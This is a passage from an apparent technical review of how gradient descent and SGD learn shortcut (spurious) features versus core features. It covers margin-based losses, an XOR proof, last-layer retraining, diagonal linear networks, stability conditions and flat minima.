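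They therefore propose losses that rise again once a margin is large enough. One of these equals the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and is its mirror image beyond that point. Spectral decoupling also belongs to this group. Puli and colleagues explain its success differently from Pezeshki and colleagues, and show that the penalty works on a linear task that violates an assumption in the latter's analysis. Squared error also rises at large margins, since it is lowest when every margin is exactly one. This fits the earlier linear example, in which squared error favoured the shortcut only for a time.

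They tested four such losses on Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and a set of online comments, where the task is to detect toxicity and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 70.8% with ordinary training and 75.9% to 80.5% with the new losses, depending on the loss. It rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on the photographs, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on the comments. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

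The 72.8% for ordinary training on the photographs is much higher than the 41.1% reported by Sagawa and colleagues and the 40.35% reported by Pezeshki and colleagues, who reached 83.24% with spectral decoupling. The gap between the ordinary-training results probably comes largely from tuning. Puli and colleagues chose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and they found differences of more than 20 percentage points between settings. They suggest that a high learning rate and a strong penalty make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing very large. If so, the learning rate can affect reliance on a shortcut without any change in the loss, and a remedy can look much better than it is when compared with poorly tuned ordinary training.

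### A proof for a nonlinear network

The two theories above are for linear models or for networks with fixed tangent features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network as it trains from random starting weights. Each input is a string of *d* entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they are the same, a rule called XOR (exclusive or). Neither entry predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share *q* of examples. The remaining entries are noise.

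The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron's input weights have a core part *w*_c in a direction useful for XOR, a shortcut part *w*_s on the third entry, and parts that help with neither. Mini-batch SGD on the logistic loss trains the input and output weights together. Every batch has new examples, so the network can't memorise the minority.

In a very short first phase, each neuron's shortcut weight comes to have the same sign as its output weight. From then on, every active neuron pushes the output in the direction the shortcut indicates. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. With η as the learning rate and θ as the initial size of each neuron's weights, the changes in the sizes of the two parts at each step are, apart from constant factors,

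$$\Delta w_s\approx\eta\,(w_s+\theta),\qquad \Delta w_c\lesssim\eta\,w_c+\eta\,\theta\,\frac{(\log d)^C}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here *C* is a constant, and the second expression is an upper bound. Both parts can grow in proportion to their size, so nothing suppresses the core feature yet. But the core feature's extra term is about √*d* times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives the shortcut a large head start.

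In the long final phase, the output depends almost entirely on the shortcut. Majority examples have margins close to a value γ, roughly the average squared shortcut weight, and minority examples have margins close to −γ. The changes become

$$\Delta w_s\approx\eta\,w_s\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}-q\right),\qquad \Delta w_c\lesssim\eta\,e^{-\gamma}w_s^2\,w_c+\text{a small term}.$$

The fraction for the shortcut, which is the one from the logistic gradient, falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as γ goes from 0 to 2, so the shortcut's growth slows. The core feature's growth slows too, because *e*^−γ shrinks much faster than the squared shortcut weight increases. This is gradient starvation in a network whose features change during training.

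LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with probability at least 1 − *d*^−C, accuracy at the end of this phase is at least 1 − *d*^−C on majority examples and at most *d*^−C on minority examples. As the number of entries grows, the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0. The training lasts about log(*d*)/η steps, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger. Without the shortcut, such a network can learn XOR with a similar amount of training.

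The theorem requires the share of minority examples to be much smaller than 1/log(*d*), so the share must go to zero as the inputs get longer. By the end of the final phase, the fraction in the shortcut's equation has fallen to about 1/log(*d*), and a larger minority share would make the shortcut weights start to shrink. The theorem also requires a wide enough network, small initial weights and a small learning rate.

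The theorem requires a batch size much larger than *d* log⁶(*d*)/θ². For *d* = 100 and θ = 0.01, the values in some of the simulations, this expression is about ten billion, whereas the simulations used batches of 5,000. The condition is about growth rates, so it doesn't set a minimum for any particular *d*, but it does mean that the theorem describes SGD with batches large enough to keep every step close to the average gradient. The proof treats gradient noise as an error to bound. The shortcut holds back the core feature because of the average gradient, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the noise of small batches would help or hurt the core feature.

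### How long recovery takes

If the minority share stays constant as the inputs get longer, the shortcut stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − *q*)/*q*). This is the same margin as in the simple logistic example, where some gradient for the core feature also remained. In simulations with a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights grew, then shrank, and several neurons learned the core feature at around step 500. The network kept some of the shortcut, with separate groups of neurons for the two features.

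LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with an idealised model of a single neuron. The shortcut weight starts at its resting value, √γ*, and the core weight starts at a small value *w*₀. The core weight then grows exponentially at a rate *R* and overtakes the shortcut weight at time τ*, where

$$\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-q}{q},\qquad R=2q(1-q)\gamma^*,\qquad \tau^*=\frac{1}{R}\log\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^*}}{w_0}.$$

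The factor 2*q*(1 − *q*) is the total gradient from the logistic example, 0.18 for 10% minority examples. The other factor, γ*, is the square of the neuron's output weight, which equals the shortcut weight in this model. Starting from a core weight of 0.01 gives these results:

| Minority share *q* | Resting shortcut weight √γ* | Growth rate *R* | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
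| 1% | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59.0 |

One unit of time is 1/η steps, so at the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, the crossing takes about 250 steps in the first case and 1,180 in the second. Cutting the minority examples tenfold therefore makes the crossing take a little under five times as long. The increase would be greater, but the larger shortcut weight comes with a larger output weight, which speeds up learning of the core feature. Starting from a core weight of 0.001 adds about 6 units of time in the first case and 25 in the second.

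These times are rough estimates because the model ignores how the growing core weight affects the margins and treats an upper bound on the core feature's growth as its actual growth. For the full network, the evidence that the core feature recovers at a constant minority share comes from simulations, and no one has proved it yet. The result of Qiu and colleagues at 99% agreement supports this, but it also relied on a constant supply of new examples.

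The phases may also be less distinct in other tasks. When Qiu and colleagues used features built up in stages, where learning a simple part helps with the next, their network learned the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. This undermines methods that stop training early and assume the examples the network still gets wrong are the minority examples.

### Core features that go largely unused

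A network that fails on minority examples might not have learned the core feature, or might have learned it but given it little weight in the final decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these possibilities by refitting only the last layer of a trained network on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the features computed by the earlier layers, so it can use the core feature only if those layers already provide it in a usable form.

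On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. These results roughly matched those of the best methods that retrain the whole network with information about the groups.

Another experiment removed the shortcut from the test images. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images. It scored 94% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. But the network had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may already have had useful features for birds.

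Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The simple digit was the shortcut, and the core feature was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the shortcut was right on 95% or 99% of training examples, networks with a refitted last layer could classify the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the core feature alone. When the shortcut was always right, the original networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Networks with a new last layer could still classify the other digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but they were much less accurate on the vehicles.

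This is roughly what we would expect from gradient starvation. A few minority examples maintain some gradient for the core feature. Without them, the network can learn that feature only before its margins on the majority examples become large. That may be enough time to learn the core feature for digits and clothing, but not for the harder photographs of vehicles. Starvation can therefore be partial, and poor accuracy on minority examples is weak evidence that a network hasn't learned the core feature.

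Hill and colleagues looked into why retraining the last layer helps. They varied the balance between groups in both the original training data and the held-out data used for retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave clear gains only when the held-out data were better balanced. At a given balance, it did about as well as training the whole network with that balance. Fresh data alone is therefore not the cure, but the earlier layers seem to contain most of what the network needs. (All of these networks had also trained on other large datasets beforehand.)

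Researchers disagree about how separately a network represents the core feature and the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that the two depend mostly on different neurons, and that retraining the last layer works by reducing the output weights of the shortcut neurons relative to those of the core neurons. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that single features in the last layer of image networks often mix core and shortcut information, which limits what retraining can achieve. It attributes most of this mixing to a common step that averages each feature over the whole image, including both bird and background. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves networks susceptible to shortcuts.

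The damage can also lie deeper in the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures the loss of core features in some layers separately from the failure of other layers to use them. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that both problems can matter. Image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a network trained on ImageNet went by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

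## Where the two methods reach the same solution, and where they part

The effects described so far come mainly from the average gradient, which GD and SGD share. Gradient noise can make a lasting difference only if it leads training to a different solution, which it doesn't do in plain linear models. The two methods start to differ in a slightly more complicated network, where each coefficient of a linear model is a product of weights.

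### Linear regression

Take a linear model with more weights than training examples, trained on squared error. Let *x*ᵢ be an input and *r*ᵢ the target minus the output. One step on a batch *S* of *B* examples gives

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in S_t}r_i\,x_i.$$

Each step adds a combination of the inputs to the weights, whether the batch holds one example or all of them. If training starts from zero, the weights therefore remain a combination of the inputs, and only one exact fit, *w*, has that form. Any other exact fit produces the same outputs on these inputs, so it equals *w* + *d*, where *d* is perpendicular to every input. Since *w* is a combination of the inputs, *d* is also perpendicular to *w*, and the other fit has squared length ‖*w*‖² + ‖*d*‖². GD and SGD thus both reach *w*, the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all exact fits.

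The learning rate, the batch size and the order of the examples affect the path training takes and whether it converges, but not which solution it reaches. From a different starting point, GD reaches the exact fit closest to that point, as Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*. The same argument works for SGD.

Suppose two training examples have inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both have target 1. The exact fits are the weights (1 − *t*, 1 − *t*, *t*) for any number *t*. Under GD the two examples always have equal errors, so the weights grow in the proportion 1 : 1 : 2 and go straight to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). SGD on one example at a time zigzags toward the same point. With a learning rate of 1/2 and alternating examples, it goes through (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4, 3/4), (3/8, 1/4, 5/8) and (3/8, 5/16, 11/16).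 The sum of squares at the point they both approach is 2/3. The sparsest exact fit (the one with the fewest nonzero weights) is (0, 0, 1). Its sum of squares is 1, so neither method finds it.

The two methods' agreement depends on there being weights that fit every example exactly. At those weights, every example's error is zero, so the gradient noise is also zero and SGD can settle. If no such weights exist, SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving around the best fit.

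### Linear classification

With the logistic loss the weights keep growing, so only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under GD it approaches the maximum-margin direction. Their theorem covers every dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly, any starting point and any sufficiently small learning rate. After *t* steps the weights are

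$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(*t*) grows no faster than log log *t*.

At large margins, an example's gradient is roughly proportional to *e*^−m, where *m* is its margin, so an example with margin 5 has about 150 times the effect of one with margin 10. As the weights grow, the gaps between margins grow too, until only the examples with the smallest margins contribute. The weights then point along a sum of those examples, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative number, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. The starting point no longer matters because the weights grow without limit.

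Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from it shrinks like 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/*t*. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This fits Hill and colleagues' finding that last layers were still far from this solution after ten times the usual training.

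SGD has the same limit for any batch size, according to a 2019 result by Nacson and colleagues cited in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025). That paper shows that the result does not hold for Adam, a popular alternative to SGD. If both examples in the three-coordinate problem have the label +1, the maximum-margin solution is again (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The result also applies to the linear task of Puli and colleagues, so smaller batches would not have changed the limit there, a maximum-margin solution that consisted mostly of the shortcut and memorised noise.

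### When each coefficient is a product

In a diagonal linear network, the output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but each coefficient βᵢ is a product of two trainable weights, *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. The network can compute the same functions as a linear model. It trains differently because the size of the weights affects how fast a coefficient changes. If *g*ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ, the gradient for *u*ᵢ is *g*ᵢ*v*ᵢ and the gradient for *v*ᵢ is *g*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

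Let every *u*ᵢ start at √2 α and every *v*ᵢ at zero, so all the coefficients start at zero and α sets the scale of the weights. Under gradient flow (GD with infinitely small steps), *u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ² stays at its initial value, 2α². It follows that

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt}=-g_i\,(u_i^2+v_i^2)=-2g_i\sqrt{\beta_i^2+\alpha^4}.$$

Once a coefficient is well above α², it grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so a coefficient with a modestly larger gradient becomes much larger than the others.

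In the three-coordinate example, both training examples contribute to the gradient for the third coefficient, but only one contributes to each of the others. The third coefficient therefore has twice the exponential growth rate. Solving the equation gives β*ᵢ* = α² sinh(2*G*ᵢ), where *G*ᵢ is the accumulated value of −*g*ᵢ. As in linear regression, *G* is a combination of the inputs, and by symmetry it has the form (*a*, *a*, 2*a*). Requiring an exact fit then determines the solution:

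| Starting scale α | First and second coefficients | Third coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.932 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A large starting scale gives almost the minimum-norm solution, and a small one almost the sparsest.

For any dataset that the network can fit exactly, gradient flow reaches the exact fit that minimises

$$\psi_\alpha(\beta)=\frac12\sum_i\left(\beta_i\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}-\sqrt{\beta_i^2+\alpha^4}+\alpha^2\right).$$

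*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) starts from this earlier result. For large α, the function is nearly proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For small α, it is close to log(1/α) times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Among the exact fits (1 − *t*, 1 − *t*, *t*) with *t* between 0 and 1, the sum of absolute values is 2 − *t*, which is smallest at (0, 0, 1).

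When the weights start at a large scale, they barely move relative to their size, so the tangent features stay nearly fixed. GD and SGD should then agree, as they do in linear regression. Differences between the two methods matter when the starting scale is small. But a very small scale slows training, because the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero.

### Noise as a smaller start

Real training takes steps of finite size, and these change the quantity that gradient flow keeps constant. Substituting the two updates into *u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ² gives

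$$u_i^2-v_i^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-\eta^2g_i^2)\,(u_i^2-v_i^2).$$

Each moderately sized step shrinks the difference, so the network ends up roughly where gradient flow would have taken it from a smaller α. GD computes *g*ᵢ from the full-data gradient, while SGD computes it from a batch. Under SGD, the average of *g*ᵢ² is the square of the full-data value plus the variance of the noise, so noise adds to the shrinkage.

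Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved a version of this for a continuous-time model of SGD with a small learning rate. With high probability, training converges to an exact fit that minimises the same kind of function as before, but with a separate effective scale for each coefficient:

$$\alpha_{\infty,i}=\alpha\exp\left(-2\eta\,s_i\int_0^\infty L(\beta_t)\,dt\right).$$

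Here *s*ᵢ is the mean square of input *i* over the training set. The integral adds up the loss over all of training, so the more slowly the loss falls, the smaller the effective scale.

They tested this on 40 examples with 100 input coordinates, only five of which determined the target. SGD found a solution with lower validation loss than GD from the same start. They then computed the effective scales from the SGD run and started GD from those scales. GD reached approximately the solution SGD had found from the larger scale, as the theorem predicts. In these experiments, the continuous-time model also closely matched the training and validation losses of ordinary SGD.

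Pesme and colleagues describe this as a systematic benefit of noise. However, a smaller scale for every coefficient guarantees a sparser solution only if the scales shrink evenly. When the scales are small but unequal, the function being minimised is approximately

$$\sum_i\log\frac{1}{\alpha_{\infty,i}}\,|\beta_i|,$$

so the coefficients whose scales shrink most carry the largest penalty. In the formula of Pesme and colleagues, those are the coefficients of inputs with a large mean square. Their simulated inputs all had the same variance, which made the shrinkage nearly even. A shortcut of much larger amplitude than the core feature would receive an extra penalty from the noise, but so would a core feature of much larger amplitude than the shortcut.

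### Large steps

Even and colleagues removed the restriction to continuous time. Their characterisation holds for GD and for SGD with any batch size, as long as training converges to an exact fit. The effective scale is

$$\alpha_{\infty,i}^2=\alpha^2\prod_t\left|1-\eta^2g_{i,t}^2\right|,$$

where *g*ᵢ,ₜ is the derivative on the batch at step *t*. (The exact statement also shifts the starting point slightly, by an amount they show to be negligible under reasonable conditions.) For inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the total shrinkage is proportional to η/*B*. Halving the batch size thus has about the same effect on the total as doubling the learning rate.

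The total doesn't explain their main experimental finding. They trained on 20 examples with 30 coordinates, three of which determined the target, and started from α = 0.1. Raising the learning rate lowered SGD's test loss and raised GD's, although it reduced the effective scales overall for both.

Even and colleagues attribute the difference to which scales shrink. At the start of training, the gradient averaged over all the examples is concentrated on the three coordinates that matter. GD therefore shrinks mainly those three scales, which penalises the coefficients that the sparse solution needs. A single example's gradient is spread over all the coordinates, because the inputs that don't matter still have random values. SGD with batches of one shrinks all the scales about equally, which brings its solution closer to the sparse one. Even and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that the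 first few steps largely set the pattern of shrinkage. The difference between GD and SGD is greatest just below the learning rate at which training diverges, where the stability of solutions also matters.

The result also depends on the inputs having a mean of zero. When every coordinate had a mean of 5, large steps helped both methods. The average gradient then points along the mean input, which is equally large in every coordinate, so GD also shrinks the scales evenly. If the mean is nonzero only on the coordinates that the sparse solution uses, large steps hurt GD again.

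The three-coordinate example allows an exact comparison of the two methods. A step multiplies *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ by 1 − η*g*ᵢ, and once a coefficient has grown well above α², it is nearly (*u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ)²/4. In SGD with batches of one, a step on the first example multiplies this sum by 1 + η*r* for the first and third coordinates. A step on the second example does the same for the second and third. The total growth factor of the third coordinate is therefore the product of the other two, which means that

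$$\beta_1\beta_2\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\beta_3.$$

This relation does not involve the learning rate or the order of the examples. With α = 0.1, SGD ends near (0.068, 0.068, 0.932) whenever it converges, as gradient flow does.

A GD step multiplies the sums for the first two coordinates by 1 + η*r*/2 and the sum for the third by 1 + η*r*. Because 1 + η*r* is less than (1 + η*r*/2)², the third coordinate falls behind, and more so with larger steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, GD ends at about (0.085, 0.085, 0.915). SGD is sparser than GD at this learning rate, but no sparser than GD with tiny steps. The formula of Pesme and colleagues also implies that SGD has no net advantage over GD with tiny steps here. The third input has twice the mean square of the others, so the noise increases its penalty just enough to cancel the benefit of a smaller scale.

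### Deeper networks

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended the analysis to diagonal networks of any depth. If all *L* layers start with the same positive weights, they remain identical during training, so each coefficient is β*ᵢ* = *u*ᵢ^L. (A difference of two such products allows negative coefficients.) With more than two layers and infinitely small steps, training reaches the exact fit that minimises

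$$\sum_i\beta_{0,i}^{-(1-2/L)}\,\beta_i-\frac L2\sum_i\beta_i^{2/L},$$

where β₀ is the vector of starting coefficients. When these are small, the first sum dominates, and it acts as a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Extra depth can make the result much sparser. If all three coefficients in the example start at 0.001, the first two end at about 0.031 with two layers and 0.006 with three.

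Finite steps add an error δ*ᵢ* to each factor β₀,ᵢ^−(1−2/L) in the first sum. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that GD and SGD converge if the learning rate is small enough, and that the length of δ is at most a constant times the largest learning rate used. The constant depends on the data, the starting point and the depth. The deviation from gradient flow is therefore at most linear in the step size, whereas an earlier analysis needed exponentially small steps. They write out the SGD proof only for nonnegative coefficients. (The printed SGD bound also contains an extra squared learning rate, which neither their description of it nor their proof supports.)

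They do not conclude that the deviation helps. The error is largest for the coefficients that move most in training, usually the ones that end up nonzero. It raises the penalty on them, so it doesn't directly promote sparsity. They apply this argument to both SGD and GD, but Even and colleagues found nearly uniform shrinkage with single-example batches and mean-zero inputs.

In practice the effect may be small. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut trained on 20 examples, each with 100 coordinates, three of them relevant, and varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.5. Their bound on the distance from the sparsest solutions depended strongly on the starting scale and hardly at all on the learning rate. However, they started from coefficients of only 0.00001. The penalty from such a small start is already large, so uneven shrinkage can change the outcome less than in the experiments of Even and colleagues.

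### Whether sparsity favours the core feature

The experiments on diagonal networks used targets that depended on only a few coordinates, so sparser solutions were also more accurate. Sparser solutions are not necessarily more accurate when the data contain shortcuts.

Suppose the third coordinate of the example is the core feature, and the first two are incidental details of the two training images. The sparse solution (0, 0, 1) is then correct everywhere. The minimum-norm solution gives some weight to the details, and on a new input (−1, −1, 1) they cancel the core feature, so the output is 0. SGD ends up closer to the sparse solution than GD with large steps, so it relies more on the core feature. This agrees with Li and colleagues' claim that mini-batch training favours core features.

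Now suppose the two examples are different species of waterbird, both photographed on water. The first two coordinates are the markings of each species, and the third is the background. The correct solution is (1, 1, 0), but the sparse solution uses only the background. For the first species with no background, (1, 0, 0), the sparse solution outputs 0 and the minimum-norm solution outputs 1/3, which at least has the right sign. GD also now does better than SGD. At α = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, GD gives each species' markings a coefficient of 0.085, compared with 0.068 for SGD. Both are far from 1, and raising α to 1 would help much more than changing the batch size.

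The second case plausibly describes many shortcuts, since one background or colour can appear across a whole class while the core feature takes many forms. In Colored MNIST, for instance, colour lies along a single direction, while the information about the digit is spread over many directions.

A minority example can make sparsity helpful again. Suppose we add a photograph of the first species on land, with −1 for the background and a fourth coordinate that is 1 for this image and 0 for the others, which the network could use to memorise the image. The exact fits are now (1 − *t*, 1 − *t*, *t*, 2*t*), and for *t* between 0 and 1 the sum of absolute values is 2 + *t*. This is smallest at *t* = 0, where the network uses only the markings. The minimum-norm solution has *t* = 2/7, so it still relies partly on the background and partly on memorisation.

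Even then, the benefit depends on how large a coefficient the network needs to memorise the image. If the fourth coordinate has the value *c* for that image instead of 1, the fit needs a coefficient of only 2*t*/*c*, and the sum becomes 2 − *t* + 2*t*/*c*. When *c* is greater than 2, the sum is smallest at *t* = 1, where the network classifies by the background and memorises the exception.

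## How mini-batch noise makes some solutions unstable

GD and SGD both stay at weights that fit every training example exactly, but training only comes close to such a solution. It can settle there only if the small remaining distance shrinks. With a large learning rate, that distance can shrink under GD but grow under SGD, so SGD can't settle at some solutions that GD can reach.

### When SGD can stay at a solution

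Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, derived the condition under which SGD stays near a solution. Let *x* be the distance of a single weight from an exact fit, and suppose the loss on example *i* is ½*a*ᵢ*x*² nearby. The curvature *a*ᵢ measures how steeply the example's loss rises on either side. The gradient is *a*ᵢ*x*, so an SGD step on this example alone, with learning rate η, multiplies the distance by 1 − η*a*ᵢ. A GD step multiplies it by 1 − η*a*, where *a* is the average curvature.

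To see what SGD does on average, square its multiplier and average over the examples. If *s*² is the variance of the curvatures, the average of *a*ᵢ² is *a*² + *s*², and the average squared distance changes by the factor

$$1-2\eta a+\eta^2(a^2+s^2)=(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2s^2.$$

SGD can stay at the solution only if this factor is at most one. For GD, only (1 − η*a*)² must be at most one, so differences between the examples don't affect its stability.

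Suppose two solutions each fit two training examples exactly, with an average curvature of 1, and the learning rate is 1.2. At the first solution, both examples have curvature 1, so each step of GD or SGD multiplies the distance to the solution by −0.2 and the squared distance by 0.04. At the second, the curvatures are 0 and 2. GD behaves the same way because the average curvature is still 1, but SGD multiplies the distance by 1 when it draws the first example and by −1.4 when it draws the second. The squared distance is therefore multiplied by 1 or 1.96, which average 1.48, so SGD moves away from the second solution. SGD can stay there only with a learning rate of up to 1, whereas GD can stay with a learning rate of up to 2.

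A few extreme runs can dominate an average of squares, so the average can be unstable even when a typical run stays near the solution. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a condition based on typical runs instead. The two conditions agree in this example. About half of the steps multiply the distance from the solution by 1.4 and the rest leave it unchanged, so a typical run is about 29 times as far away after 20 steps.

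Larger batches average out some of the differences between examples. Drawing batches of *B* without repeats multiplies the term η²*s*² by (*N* − *B*)/(*B*(*N* − 1)), the same factor that scales the variance of the gradient noise. In a network with many weights, the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, replaces the curvature. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Wu and colleagues call the corresponding measure of how much the examples' Hessians differ "non-uniformity". Stability requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η and, for small batches, the non-uniformity to be at most about √*B*/η.

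In a linear model, the curvature is the same at every solution, so the condition determines whether training converges but not which solution it reaches, as in the linear regression example. In a nonlinear network, the curvature varies between solutions. The analysis assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the solution. This holds for squared error but not for cross-entropy, where the curvature vanishes as the loss goes to zero, so Wu and colleagues used squared error in their experiments.

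In one of these, they used GD with a learning rate of 0.1 to fit 1,200 small pictures of clothing, 200 of which had random labels. The solution had a non-uniformity of 51.7 and a test accuracy of 71.4%. They then continued training from this solution with other settings. SGD with batches of four should be stable only where the non-uniformity is at most 20, and it moved away from the solution within a few steps, ending at a test accuracy of 72.4%. With batches of 100, the limit is about 100, and SGD stayed near the solution, ending at 70.9%.

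The speed of the escape is evidence for instability, because random noise alone would take far longer to push the weights out of a stable valley. But GD also left the solution when the learning rate rose to 0.3, and it ended at 72.7% accuracy, so a larger full-batch step improved accuracy as much as small batches did.

### A penalty on uneven gradients

Noise also changes the path of training at learning rates too small to cause instability. A GD step follows the gradient in a straight line, while gradient flow would keep turning as the gradient changes. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) shows that GD with a small learning rate follows gradient flow more closely if the loss includes a penalty on the squared gradient. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this to SGD. The average SGD run approximately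 follows gradient flow on the modified loss

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2+\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma(\theta),$$

$$\Gamma(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

As before, *L* is the average of the losses ℓᵢ over the *N* training examples, θ the weights, η the learning rate and *B* the batch size. The first penalty applies to both gradient descent and SGD, and is large where the full gradient is large. The second applies only to SGD, and is large where Γ, the average squared distance between the examples' gradients and the full gradient, is large. For small batches, its coefficient is proportional to η/*B*.

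The formula gives the position after one pass through the data, averaged over all possible batch orders. It assumes that each pass uses every example once and that η*N*/*B* is small. Smith and colleagues call the second assumption an extreme approximation. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The best learning rate was 1/64 with batches of 32, so η*N*/*B* was about 24.

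The formula also fails when the learning rate is close to the point of instability. At the second solution in the earlier example, one pass through both training examples multiplies the distance from the solution by −1.4, whereas gradient flow on the modified loss would shrink it to about 0.5%. Both penalties are zero at any exact fit, so the modified loss can affect which exact fit training approaches but can't explain why SGD leaves this one.

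Smith and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it to the loss explicitly and training with a learning rate of 1/512, where the penalty's natural effect is weak. Test accuracy rose, and the best strength for the explicit penalty matched the best learning rate for ordinary SGD. They also tried taking several smaller steps on each batch before drawing the next, which keeps the noise about the same but weakens the penalty. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen. They conclude that, at least for this network and dataset, the benefit of SGD comes from the finite size of its steps and not from randomness itself. They caution that the penalty may not help on every task.

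### Flat minima

These results make more precise an older explanation of why networks trained with small batches often do better on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) reported that large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima, while small-batch training ends in flat ones. They attributed the difference to gradient noise and argued that sharp minima do worse on new data.

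The usual argument for why wide valleys generalize better assumes that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A small shift raises the loss a lot at the bottom of a narrow valley and only a little in a wide one. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) calls this assumption common but unjustified. It seems especially doubtful for shortcuts. If the shortcut is right on 90% of training images and 10% of test images, the lowest point of the test loss may be far from the shortcut solution, in which case a wide valley around that solution gives no protection.

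*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises a more basic objection, that a ReLU network's sharpness can change without changing what the network computes. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output the same. In the smallest case, the output is the product of two weights and the target is 1. With squared error, the sharpness at an exact fit is the sum of the squared weights. It is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), although both give the same output.

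This objection applies to flatness as an explanation of test accuracy, not to the stability condition. With a learning rate of 0.5, GD can stay at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Training that leaves a sharp solution may therefore reach a flatter version of the same function, which would use the shortcut just as much.

Some researchers have responded with measures that such rescaling doesn't affect, as in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025). But flatness of any kind may be an unreliable guide. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes cases in which the flattest solutions for two-layer ReLU networks provably do well on new data, and others in which some of the flattest solutions do badly. Methods that seek flat solutions still did well in some of the second group of cases, so something other than flatness must explain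 their success. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that common techniques for improving accuracy on new data, such as penalties on large weights, often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness.

### Noise in the labels

The clearest proofs that noise favours flat solutions concern label noise rather than mini-batch noise. In SGD with label noise, each step adds a fresh random error to the labels before computing the gradient. This noise persists at an exact fit, where mini-batch noise disappears, so the weights keep moving and can drift from one exact fit to another.

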